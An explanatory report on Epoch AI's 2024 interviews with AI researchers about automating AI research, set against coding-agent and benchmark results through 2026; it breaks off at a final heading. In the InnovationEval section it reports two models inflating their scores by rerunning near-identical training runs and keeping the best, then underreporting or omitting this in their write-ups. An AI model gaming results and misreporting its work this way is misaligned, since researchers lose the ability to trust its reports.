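# Epoch AI's 2024 interviews with AI researchers on automating AI research

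## What did the study ask, and whom?

David Owen published *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* in August 2024 for Epoch AI, a research group that measures and forecasts AI progress. He interviewed eight AI researchers for about an hour each about their daily work and which parts of it AI might automate in the next five years. All eight expected AI to automate engineering tasks (writing, optimising and debugging code for experiments) in that period, rather than choosing research directions or interpreting results, but they disagreed widely about how much of the engineering it would take over.

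Here, AI research and development (AI R&D) means the work of AI researchers and engineers, from choosing a question to coding, running and interpreting experiments. Owen's full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), excludes related work such as chip design, which affects AI progress but is not usually part of an AI researcher's job.

Forecasters care about this kind of automation because it might change how fast AI improves. Owen traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". More recently, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of advances into months. They mainly focus on software, because a company can use a better model in its own research almost at once, whereas better chips usually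 take years of manufacturing and construction. They also suspect that AI research will be automated earlier than most other work, since it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and offers a large commercial advantage to whoever automates it. Forecasters therefore need some idea of which research tasks AI will take over, and when.

### What the surveys had left open

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues had already asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues when machines would be able to do human work. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For every *occupation* becoming fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same event, the 50% date was 2116. The combined forecast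 even put the full automation of "AI researcher", one of the listed occupations, later than the date for all human tasks together, which is hard to reconcile with the definitions. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. People who named a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while the answers of people who named a probability for a given year implied 34 years.

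Owen cites this survey as finding that over half of researchers saw at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to do all of an AI researcher's tasks by 2044. Owen adds in a footnote that the figure strictly concerns high-level machine intelligence, which includes AI research by definition, and that other phrasings led to different results. The 2044 date is the median respondent's, which is presumably why it differs from the combined forecast of 2047. Individual answers ranged from years to centuries.

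Owen wanted the reasons behind researchers' predicted dates for automating AI research, explained in terms of particular tasks, because the dates alone don't explain much. Two people who predict 2030 and 2090 may disagree about what AI will be able to do, or they may agree about that and disagree about what research requires.

Economists have tried to predict automation without asking people when it will happen, for example by scoring tasks on the skills they need or by matching job descriptions to patents. Owen considers the record of these methods mixed. Across the whole economy, they explain perhaps 1 to 10% of the changes in hiring and wages during earlier waves of automation. They also can't be used to predict narrower outcomes, such as when AI could replace half of the researcher-hours that go into developing a leading language model.

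Owen took two ideas from economists. The first is that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, so a job can survive while its contents change. The second is that automation can be full, where AI does a task from start to finish in place of a person, or partial, where the person still does the task but AI makes them faster. Economists also speak of deskilling, where a tool lowers the skill a task requires. Owen puts the coding assistants of 2024 partly in this category because they seemed to help less skilled programmers more. The difference between full and partial automation matters a lot for forecasts because a researcher who must still attend to every task limits the gain from any assistant. That limit disappears for a task that AI can do alone.

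Owen had three goals for the study. The first was to describe the tasks of AI research in enough detail to show where automation would be easy and where it would have the largest effects. The second was to learn what researchers expect and why they disagree. The third was to collect their opinions on evaluations, which here means tests of what AI systems can do on tasks taken from AI research.

### How the interviews ran

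The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, paid for the work. In February 2025, the government announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

Owen used an interview guide with five parts:

1. an introduction covering context and terminology (5 minutes);
2. a walk through a typical day and its main tasks (10 to 20 minutes);
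3. predictions about automation over the next five years, with the reasons for them and the likely effects (10 to 20 minutes);
4. reactions to two specific evaluations (20 to 40 minutes);
5. ideas about evaluations in general (5 to 20 minutes).

The minimum times add up to 50 minutes of an hour-long interview, which left little extra time. The predictions that readers now quote from the study come from 10 to 20 minutes of conversation per person. Evaluations took up the largest share of the hour.

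Both evaluations came from test suites that were still under development. In the first, an AI system receives a model's code and trained weights and has to replace the model's attention mechanism, the component that relates each piece of a text to the others, with a "sparse" version that makes fewer comparisons. It then has to fine-tune the altered model and measure its performance. In the second, the system has to find and fix a timing error in code written for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics chips. Owen picked them because they resembled real research, unlike the competition problems in many older tests, and because they were too hard for the AI systems of 2024 but easier than an unsolved research problem.

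Owen then applied thematic analysis, a standard method for interview material. He identified recurring themes in the answers to each question, recorded which participants had raised each one, and went back over the material to include the follow-up questions. The counts in the report, such as "six participants", are therefore one person's classification of open-ended answers rather than a tally of options that participants selected.

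### The eight researchers

Owen found people through recent publications, professional contacts and referrals, and invited them directly. Candidates needed papers at leading machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS or ICML, or similar experience. Owen focused on people who had invented new architectures or algorithms, devised ways to improve a model after its main training, or helped to build large models.

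Three of the eight researchers worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Four had experience developing large language models, at leading companies or on major open-source models; three of them worked mainly on training and one on evaluating finished models. The other four researched post-training improvements, architectures and algorithms, or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model). Six mostly did their own technical work, and two described their jobs as mainly management.

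That is a decent spread for eight people, but it leaves only two or three in each group, and the mix could affect the results. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, in August and September 2025, and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at frontier labs. If a similar divide already existed in 2024, Owen's tallies depend partly on how many people from each group agreed to be interviewed. Small samples are normal in this kind of work, though. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five people.

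Owen writes that eight interviews give a sense of how opinions differ "and even which opinions are more prevalent". The claim about prevalence seems too strong. The eight were not a random sample of the field, but even if they had been, six of them sharing a view would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with anywhere from about 35% to 97% of researchers holding it. If all eight shared the view, the proportion in the field could still be as low as 63%.

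Owen asked participants which tasks were amenable to automation within five years but, unlike Grace and colleagues, did not ask for probabilities or dates. Most participants stressed that they had low confidence and were describing the scenario they found most likely. Their answers therefore can't be scored the way a forecast such as "70% by 2029" can. The interviews are much better evidence of how researchers reason about automation. Even in a group this small, it is useful to know when people who disagree about the pace of automation name the same obstacles, and a questionnaire about dates would not have shown this.

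### What AI researchers do all day

Owen started from an existing description of machine-learning research as a loop: a researcher designs an experiment, runs it, analyses the result and tries again. The participants' accounts added detail to this description. The table lists the four stages, the subtasks Owen distinguished within them, and an example of each stage from the interviews (P1 to P8 are the participants).

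| Stage | Subtasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning; detailed planning | P4 predicts how much a change will improve a system, then plans an experiment whose two possible outcomes would settle the matter |
| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering; performance engineering; debugging | P5 cannot load a saved model, so tries a single machine first and then adds complications one at a time |
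| Running experiments | Organising distributed training; monitoring training runs | P4 keeps a large spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each should run |
| Analysing results | Interpreting results; examining examples; working out why a system behaves as it does | P2 finds a subtask on which a model scores 50% and traces most of the errors to one behaviour |

Owen's category "designing experiments" includes nearly all the programming, though its name suggests planning. Prototype engineering produces a first working version of an idea, as simple as possible. Performance engineering improves a measurable property of working code, such as its speed or memory use. Both involve debugging. P3 expected to need about five rounds of debugging for something as complex as UL2, a method for training language models.

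Hypothesis creation also divides into high-level planning, where researchers choose a research direction, and detailed planning, where they turn it into particular experiments. Senior advisers often do the high-level planning and delegate the detailed planning to their juniors, which may be relevant to whether people could delegate it to a machine.

The stages do not follow a strict order. A researcher building a prototype to test a new architecture may get a strange result, form a hypothesis about its cause and run a small experiment to check it, all within the original experiment. The mix of work also differs between jobs. Only two participants distinguished organising training runs from monitoring them, and for both this was a substantial part of the work. Those who ran small experiments barely mentioned it. Six participants also talked about the importance of communication, mostly informal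 talk within a project, and seven mentioned studying other people's work, both of which fall outside these stages.

Owen's main finding about the research loop is that engineering and debugging take far longer than planning and choosing hypotheses. Six participants emphasised that planning and the choice of hypotheses are extremely important, and P3 explained that a project on an uninteresting topic stays uninteresting however well it is carried out. Yet their descriptions suggest that this part is quick, to the extent that it takes up separate time at all. All eight participants described engineering and debugging as both important and time-consuming, although the more senior ones spent less time on them as they moved towards managing other researchers. P3 guessed that debugging made up around 70% of coding time, if it includes everything that happens after the code first fails to work.

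Automating engineering could matter even if AI never had a good research idea, but the researchers' estimates of the effect differed. P4 thought an agent that could implement and run well-defined experiments by itself would automate 60% of P4's working time. If the agent did that work instantly, P4 would finish projects 2.5 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.4), since the other 40% would take as long as before. P8 said the same ability would save "hours or days in a multi-month project", or a few per cent. Both were guessing, and they do different research.

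Thinking and engineering are also hard to separate. Owen concedes that it is unclear how to measure the time spent on hypotheses, because forming them overlaps with designing experiments and reading. P8 regarded writing the code oneself as part of understanding a new problem. If so, some of the time that looks like engineering is also spent thinking. Owen suggested using screen recordings to measure researchers' time instead of relying on their recollections. Epoch AI has since drawn up a more detailed list of more than sixty research tasks, announced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

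## Which tasks did the researchers expect AI to take over within five years?

Although all eight researchers expected AI to take over engineering first, Owen groups their predictions into three outlooks, according to how far they thought it would get:

- Two participants were pessimistic. They thought AI might help with easier software engineering but would do little for research. P1 wanted AI that could find the simple truth in messy data, and considered next-token prediction, the way language models learn, "a far cry away from that behavior".
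- Four were somewhat optimistic. They expected AI assistants to keep improving and to help with research, but to do few tasks alone. P4 thought the effect was "mainly about acceleration of the code".
- Two were extremely optimistic. They expected agents (AI systems that use tools and take many steps by themselves) to program and run experiments that a researcher describes in ordinary language. P7 predicted that "the model would both manage the code base and run the experiments".

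The six people in the first two groups mostly imagined a better version of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, or tools that check code for common mistakes. The two extreme optimists' later descriptions of how they spend their working time suggested that agents could do half or more of their current work. The participants who expected to delegate large tasks still mostly saw people doing the planning and analysis, so "extremely optimistic" here means expecting AI to do a lot of the engineering but not to be an automated researcher.

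### Why engineering came first

The table shows how easy Owen judged each subtask to automate, and why. His ratings summarise the interviews as a whole; the interview guide had no question asking participants to score each subtask.

| Subtask | Ease of automation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Harder | It needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
| Detailed planning | Unclear | Participants disagreed about how formulaic it is, though researchers already delegate some of it |
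| Prototype engineering | Easier | Coding assistants will probably keep improving |
| Performance engineering | Unclear | Opinions differed on AI's reasoning and reliability, though partial automation would help |
| Debugging | Easier | Fixes are easier to check, and fixing even simple errors is useful |
| Organising distributed training (across many machines) | Unclear | AI's training data lacks many of the details, which may or may not matter |
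| Monitoring training runs | Easier | The work is often repetitive, though it may need high reliability |
| Analysing results | Harder | It needs high reliability and deep reasoning about new situations |

The three "easier" subtasks are also among the time-consuming ones, so AI could save researchers many hours without helping them choose better projects.

Two participants also thought AI could help to create or select training data, but they said less about this than about coding.

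Later interviews support the same order. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 17 described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently and eventually makes scientific discoveries. The order was probably the safest part of the predictions, though. Programmers already used coding assistants widely in 2024, so it was easy to expect more progress in programming than in choosing research directions.

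### What stood in the way

Participants named five weaknesses that AI would have to overcome. Owen counted how many people raised each one and how many of them expected it to improve substantially within five years.

Four participants discussed reliability, and two of them expected it to improve greatly. All four pointed out that someone has to check an unreliable AI's work. If an agent saves five hours of coding but its code takes five hours to check, the researcher gains no time. P5 gave the example of asking an agent to test a method from a published paper. If the agent reports that the method failed, the researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake, so the team could abandon a good idea. P2 had found that AI-written code contained errors that took time to debug, and that AI was worse than a human engineer at explaining what the code was meant to do.

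Open-ended planning also came up in four interviews, and again two people expected a large improvement. P6 imagined asking an agent to raise a model's score on some test from 75% to 80%, leaving the agent to decide what to try. P6 expected such tasks to be more common and harder to automate than well-specified ones.

Three participants mentioned long-context reasoning, the ability to use a large amount of information at once, such as all the code in a project. Only one of them expected it to improve a lot. Companies were advertising models that could accept millions of tokens (short pieces of text), but P2 argued that accepting a long text is a different ability from using it well.

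Two participants raised deep reasoning, which included working out how one design decision affects other parts of a system and inventing useful abstractions. Neither expected AI to get much better at it. P1 described looking for a way to write CUDA code that suits both deep learning and the hardware, and found GPT-4's reasoning "a little bit too shallow" for this.

Two participants raised a final obstacle, novelty, and neither expected AI to get much better at handling it. P6 pointed to new training methods that work on very large models but have never worked on small ones. A researcher in the Forethought interviews gave the possible example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and may not improve GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3. Some tasks may also be unfamiliar to AI because nobody has written them down. Much of P5's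 work was solving problems in large computing clusters, and research papers rarely describe such problems.

Open-ended planning, deep reasoning and novelty mostly affect creating hypotheses and analysing results, which helps to explain the ratings in the table. But the counts are small. Only two researchers said they didn't expect deep reasoning to improve much, and the other six may not have brought it up.

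Participants also described practical obstacles that could remain even if AI became capable enough. Two said that researchers need to know their own code well. P8, who saw programming as part of understanding a problem, said this included keeping track of the decisions behind the code in case something went wrong later. A more reliable agent would not remove this obstacle, because the researcher would still have to study its code.

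Three participants thought there might be too little computing power for AI agents. Agents need chips to run, and more if they carry out experiments, so a lab might prefer to use its spare capacity for its researchers' experiments or for larger models. The Forethought interviews described a future in which a company already had enough computing power for its AI workers, but most of the five interviewees still expected the time needed to run experiments to be the main limit on progress. Owen's participants worried less about other practical problems, such as connecting agents to a lab's existing code, which they thought people could probably solve.

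### The two test tasks

For each of the two evaluations, Owen asked participants how much of their time they would save if an agent could do similar work on its own.

The first task is to give a trained language model sparse attention. Ordinary attention compares each token in a text with itself and every token before it, so a text of *n* tokens needs *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons, or about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 50 million for 10,000. Sparse attention makes only some of these comparisons. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a method with a sparsity of 0.9 makes only 10% of them, which would be about 5 million for the 10,000-token text.

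The task is well defined but still involves some design, because the programmer has to decide which comparisons to keep. The programmer could compare each token only with nearby tokens, or keep or drop whole blocks of comparisons. Choosing comparisons individually can preserve more of the important information, but it makes the chip read its memory in an irregular pattern, which can cancel the gain in speed.

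The timing error in the second task involves CUDA streams. A stream is a queue of operations that a graphics chip carries out in order. The chip can work on several streams at the same time, but the programmer must make one stream wait before it uses a result from another. *CUDA semantics* (2017), part of the documentation for the machine-learning library PyTorch, gives an example of this error. One stream fills a table with random numbers and a second stream adds them up. If the programmer forgets to make the second stream wait, it may start adding before the first has finished. The main fix is to add one line of code, but the programmer first has to notice that it is missing.

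Five participants thought an agent that could implement and run well-defined experiments would speed up AI research significantly, and three thought it would make little difference. P4 expected it to save 60% of working time. The task closely matched P4's own work, which had included at least a month of implementing different kinds of sparse attention. P8 expected to save only a few per cent of a project and thought the programming involved was "not that complicated".

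Debugging had slightly more support. Six participants thought an agent that could do it would speed up research, and two did not. Only six people in total saw a large benefit from either task, so the five who valued automated experiments must all have valued automated debugging too. The sixth expected a large benefit only from debugging.

Most participants were reluctant to estimate how much time automated debugging would save, and six stressed that some bugs are far harder than others. Three thought that fixing even fairly easy bugs could make a significant difference. Three also pointed out that an error with a clear message may be easier to fix than a program that runs normally but gives the wrong result. P8 said that solving the second kind would be "infinitely more useful". Stream errors can be of the second kind, because a sum that starts too early may come out wrong without any error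 message. Whether the agent starts with an error message or only a suspicious number therefore partly determines how hard the test is and how much passing it would impress someone like P8.

Fixes can also be harder to check than they look. *CUDA Beaver* (Li, Fazzini and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI models 213 broken CUDA programs to repair. The best model repaired 55.5% of them if any correct program counted. But about a third of the successful repairs that took a model more than one attempt ran slower than a reference program. The models sometimes removed an error by replacing a fast design with a simpler, slower one, which would be a poor trade for a researcher who needs the speed.

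### Did the pessimists expect less from AI?

Owen reports that six of the eight researchers doubted that AI would be able to do tasks like these in the near future. Six also thought that such an AI would speed up research, but they were not the same six. The researchers disagreed separately about whether AI could do these tasks soon and whether it would speed up research if it could.

The four somewhat optimistic participants agreed with the two extreme optimists that capable agents would be valuable, but doubted that such agents would arrive within five years. The two pessimists also doubted that passing the tests would help research much, because they thought their work depended on harder and more open-ended problems. Owen concludes that the pessimists could have expected about the same abilities from AI as everyone else did, but found them less useful.

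If that's right, an agent that passes both tests would not change the pessimists' minds. They would want to see it solve an open-ended problem, or see researchers finish whole projects sooner.

The evidence for this interpretation is only suggestive. Without dates from the participants, nobody can check whether the pessimists' expectations matched the others'. P1, one of the two pessimists, also doubted AI's capability, and thought it was far from the reasoning needed to design good CUDA code. The interpretation better fits P8, whose objections were mostly about usefulness. P8 was probably the other pessimist, although Owen does not say so.

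P1 said that AI could improve productivity by "at most, in my view, a 20 to 50% improvement", and called even that optimistic. Owen summarises this as an upper limit on the improvement in P1's work, but in the full quotation P1 was talking only about partial automation and gave no limit for AI that replaces a person's labour. Owen also reports that P1 doubted that agents would speed up research soon, but saw them as a possible cause of sudden and substantial acceleration.

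P1's 50% and P4's 60% are compatible because P1 estimated how much faster a person could work with an assistant, while P4 estimated how much of the work an agent could take over. Someone could accept both figures and still be unsure whether AI will remain an assistant for the next five years, the question that divided the optimists.

### What the participants would measure

When Owen asked how they would detect AI speeding up AI research, five participants suggested measuring how much more productive researchers become with AI tools, rather than testing what agents can do alone. Participants' preferences mostly matched their predictions. The extreme optimists wanted tests of agents, the pessimists emphasized productivity most, and the somewhat optimistic participants saw advantages in both. If AI mainly helps people work faster, a test that counts only tasks completed without a person will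 miss most of its effect.

Participants also suggested ways to improve the tests of agents. Four wanted more variety within each type of task, so that an agent could not do well just because one problem resembled its training data. This is a risk with sparse attention, because Nawrot and colleagues counted more than 150 papers with the term in their titles between January 2025 and January 2026. Two participants wanted tests to examine reliability, for example by comparing an agent's average performance with its best. P5 suggested dividing a task into perhaps 15 steps and scoring each one, which would show progress before any agent could finish the whole task.

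Three participants wanted tests to focus on time-consuming work that looks easy to automate, such as monitoring training runs. Two wanted tests of especially difficult tasks that might hold up research after AI had automated everything else. Forecasters could use the first kind of test to estimate how much time AI could save soon, and the second to identify what might limit the gains later.

Productivity has also been difficult to measure. In August 2025, METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, began an experiment in which it randomly decided whether software developers could use AI on each of their tasks. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most,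 and METR concluded that its results likely underestimated the benefit.

Asking people how much AI helps them is easier, but they may not know. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI leads people to do things that are now quick but not very important, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. Both figures may also be too high, since developers in an earlier METR study overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points.

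Owen suggested using productivity measurements for AI assistants and capability tests for agents. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) roughly follow Owen's division of research into tasks and propose a wider set of measurements, combining tests of agents with randomised experiments, staff surveys and records of how researchers spend their time, because each method has different weaknesses. They also point out that current tests mainly cover software engineering and provide much less evidence of whether AI can come up with research ideas or choose between them.

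## How do those expectations compare with the coding agents of 2025 and 2026?

The researchers were looking five years ahead, to about August 2029, so a comparison in December 2026 is only interim. Predictions that AI would stay limited could already have been proven wrong, but predictions of major progress still have until 2029 to come true. At the leading AI companies, agents already do more engineering on their own than six of the eight researchers expected by 2029. The agents are much weaker at generating research ideas and judging results, as all eight expected.

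### Engineering

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. A person may still decide what each piece of code should do and check it afterwards, so this figure doesn't mean that Claude did 90% of the engineering. Anthropic separately estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

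OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked, up from less than one before June. Running time is a weak measure of output, since several agents may try the same thing, so OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of task, using the list of research tasks in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they wrote more of it, monitored training runs much more, and gave more technical help.

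In November, OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) that estimates how often agents finish a task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

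These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. Researchers probably don't give agents much work that they expect them to fail at, which raises the success rate. As agents improve, researchers may also give them harder tasks, which lowers it. Suppose agents succeed at 60 of 100 easy tasks, and researchers then add 100 harder ones and the agents complete 30 of them. The success rate falls from 60% to 45%, even though the agents are no worse and complete more tasks. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not explain the whole increase.

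A success rate below half can still save time. An agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks saves 1.4 hours per task on average, so delegating is worthwhile if writing the request and checking the result take less time than that. Four of Owen's participants described this reliability problem, and it remains. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

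The table compares Owen's ratings with OpenAI's evidence.

| Subtask | Ease of automation (2024) | OpenAI's evidence (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | Agents finished 79% of delegated tasks without help |
| Debugging | Easier | Researchers ask colleagues for technical help less often |
| Performance engineering | Unclear | Agents finished 25% of delegated tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models |
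| Organising distributed training | Unclear | Staff say agents are very good at fixing problems with research infrastructure |
| High-level planning | Harder | It makes up a tiny share of what agents write |

The match is decent, particularly for monitoring. Code that runs and serves models is only roughly equivalent to performance engineering, but the gap between 79% and 25% suggests that "engineering" is too broad for a single forecast.

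P5 expected AI to struggle with problems in large computing clusters because research papers rarely describe them. Yet attendance has fallen at the office hours that several OpenAI teams set up for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Perhaps agents depend less on having seen such problems in training data than P5 expected, because they can read the company's own code and logs.

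The small share for planning is harder to interpret, because a plan may take ten lines and its code thousands. Planning would then be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities is better evidence that planning has not moved to agents.

### METR's measurements

METR tests agents on a fixed set of tasks, which avoids the problem of researchers choosing what to delegate. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes about half of the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026.

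That was too low. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the three doublings from five hours to forty take just under 11 months.

These figures have become less precise as the models have improved. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, but most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains. To measure how long a longer task takes, somebody has to spend days on it, so METR had few of them and often estimated the human time instead. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

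*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones for the November update. The speed of improvement is better established than the level agents have reached. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

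There is also a large gap between agents' performance on METR's tasks and on ordinary research work. The best agents succeed about half the time on METR tasks that take a person 40 hours. Agents at OpenAI succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks that take a person two to four hours. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's researchers use a mixture of models and the two organisations estimate human time differently. But OpenAI has said that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes as easier and more verifiable.

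### Research ideas

Two years after the interviews, David Owen returned to the subject with an experiment. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can invent a machine-learning method as good as one that people recently published. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a language model to learn from its earlier mistakes. The agents tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to invent a method that beat a strong existing one. This required the whole research loop described in the interviews, from choosing a hypothesis to interpreting the results.

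Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and left out gains from exploiting chance. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Epoch AI put Fable 5's gain at 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

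Both models also exaggerated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the better scores. If a method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, so this can make a useless method look like an improvement. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A researcher would have to check all of this work, which makes the agents much less useful.

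InnovationEval has so far used only one paper, and it was a successful one. Most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail too, so it might be fairer to compare agents with a researcher who had the same budget and no guarantee that a better method existed.

That excuse applies less well to Owen and Bye's later runs. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they only needed to implement a known idea, but they still fell short of its results. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. This closely resembles the failure P5 worried about in 2024, because the method was good and the agent was at fault.

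The result is also relevant to one of the two test tasks from the interviews, adding sparse attention to a model, which also involves implementing a known method and measuring its effect but is probably simpler. The closest evidence for the other task, fixing a timing error in CUDA code, comes from the *CUDA Beaver* test, where even the best model left many programs broken. Neither result suggests that an agent could do this kind of work without someone checking it.

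*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two real research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. *InnovatorBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in agents from a year earlier. Models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 did fairly well when a research task was mostly code, but struggled to design algorithms and to make good decisions over a long project. They gave up too early, managed their computing resources badly and relied on standard templates.

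METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI capability, and METR's researchers found none of the tests useful. But Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

Analysing results, which Owen also rated as harder to automate, remains difficult too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

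### Why did mathematics go so differently?

None of the participants who raised deep reasoning or novelty as obstacles expected AI to get much better at them within five years, but in mathematics it has. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which computer scientists had been trying to prove since the late 1970s. It would be hard to describe these proofs as shallow reasoning or as copies of something in the training data.

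P1 expected mathematics, research and first-rate software engineering to become possible together, once AI learned to find simple truths in messy data, but AI has advanced further in some of these areas than in others. P1 may still have been right that next-token prediction would not be enough, because companies have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed.

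A popular explanation for the difference is that a proof is easier to check than a research idea. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure, and a computer can automatically check a proof or run a program's tests. OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture was formalized in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, a day after the models found it. A choice of research direction can't be checked this way, and it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the explanation, since the three measures on which it finds faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics.

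But InnovationEval doesn't fit it very well, because the agents there had a clear numerical target and still failed. The records of new discoveries don't fit neatly either. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports a sharp increase in the rate at which people and AI find security flaws, some increase in mathematics, and no dramatic one in optimisation, where it is often easy to measure whether a new solution is better. These records include only public discoveries, so companies may have found better optimisations and kept them secret.

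A narrower version of the explanation seems more plausible, in which what matters is how much computation each check takes and how exact the answer is. Lean can check a proof without training anything, and it either accepts the proof or doesn't. Each experiment in InnovationEval used up part of a limited computing budget and returned a score that varied by chance, and the two models exploited that variation. If this is right, agents should do best at research where experiments are small, quick and unambiguous. P6's example, a training method that works only on very large models, would be among the last things they learn to discover.

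The two groups of results were also selected differently. Companies can try AI on many open problems and announce the ones it solves, while Owen and Bye chose one task in advance and reported what happened. This probably explains some of the contrast between AI's brilliant results in mathematics and its mediocre results in AI research.

### Productivity

Early measurements of AI's effect on productivity were discouraging. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. P1 had considered a productivity improvement of 20 to 50% optimistic for an assistant. With that improvement, a 100-minute task would take 67 to 83 minutes, but METR's developers would have needed 119.

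Those developers used early-2025 models, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest. The follow-up that METR began in August 2025 probably understated the benefit of using AI.

OpenAI asked its researchers a different question, about what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, someone who prefers a team of six with agents to a team of ten without them must think agents make each person at least 1.67 times as productive (10 ÷ 6). The implied gain is smaller if each additional person adds less than the one before, and the choice was also hypothetical.

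Some participants worried that labs would rather spend scarce chips on experiments than on agents. By October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the answer about computing power suggests that researcher would give up a good part of the team's experiments to keep them. Computing power may still limit research as a whole, but it hasn't kept OpenAI from using agents heavily.

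### The three outlooks so far

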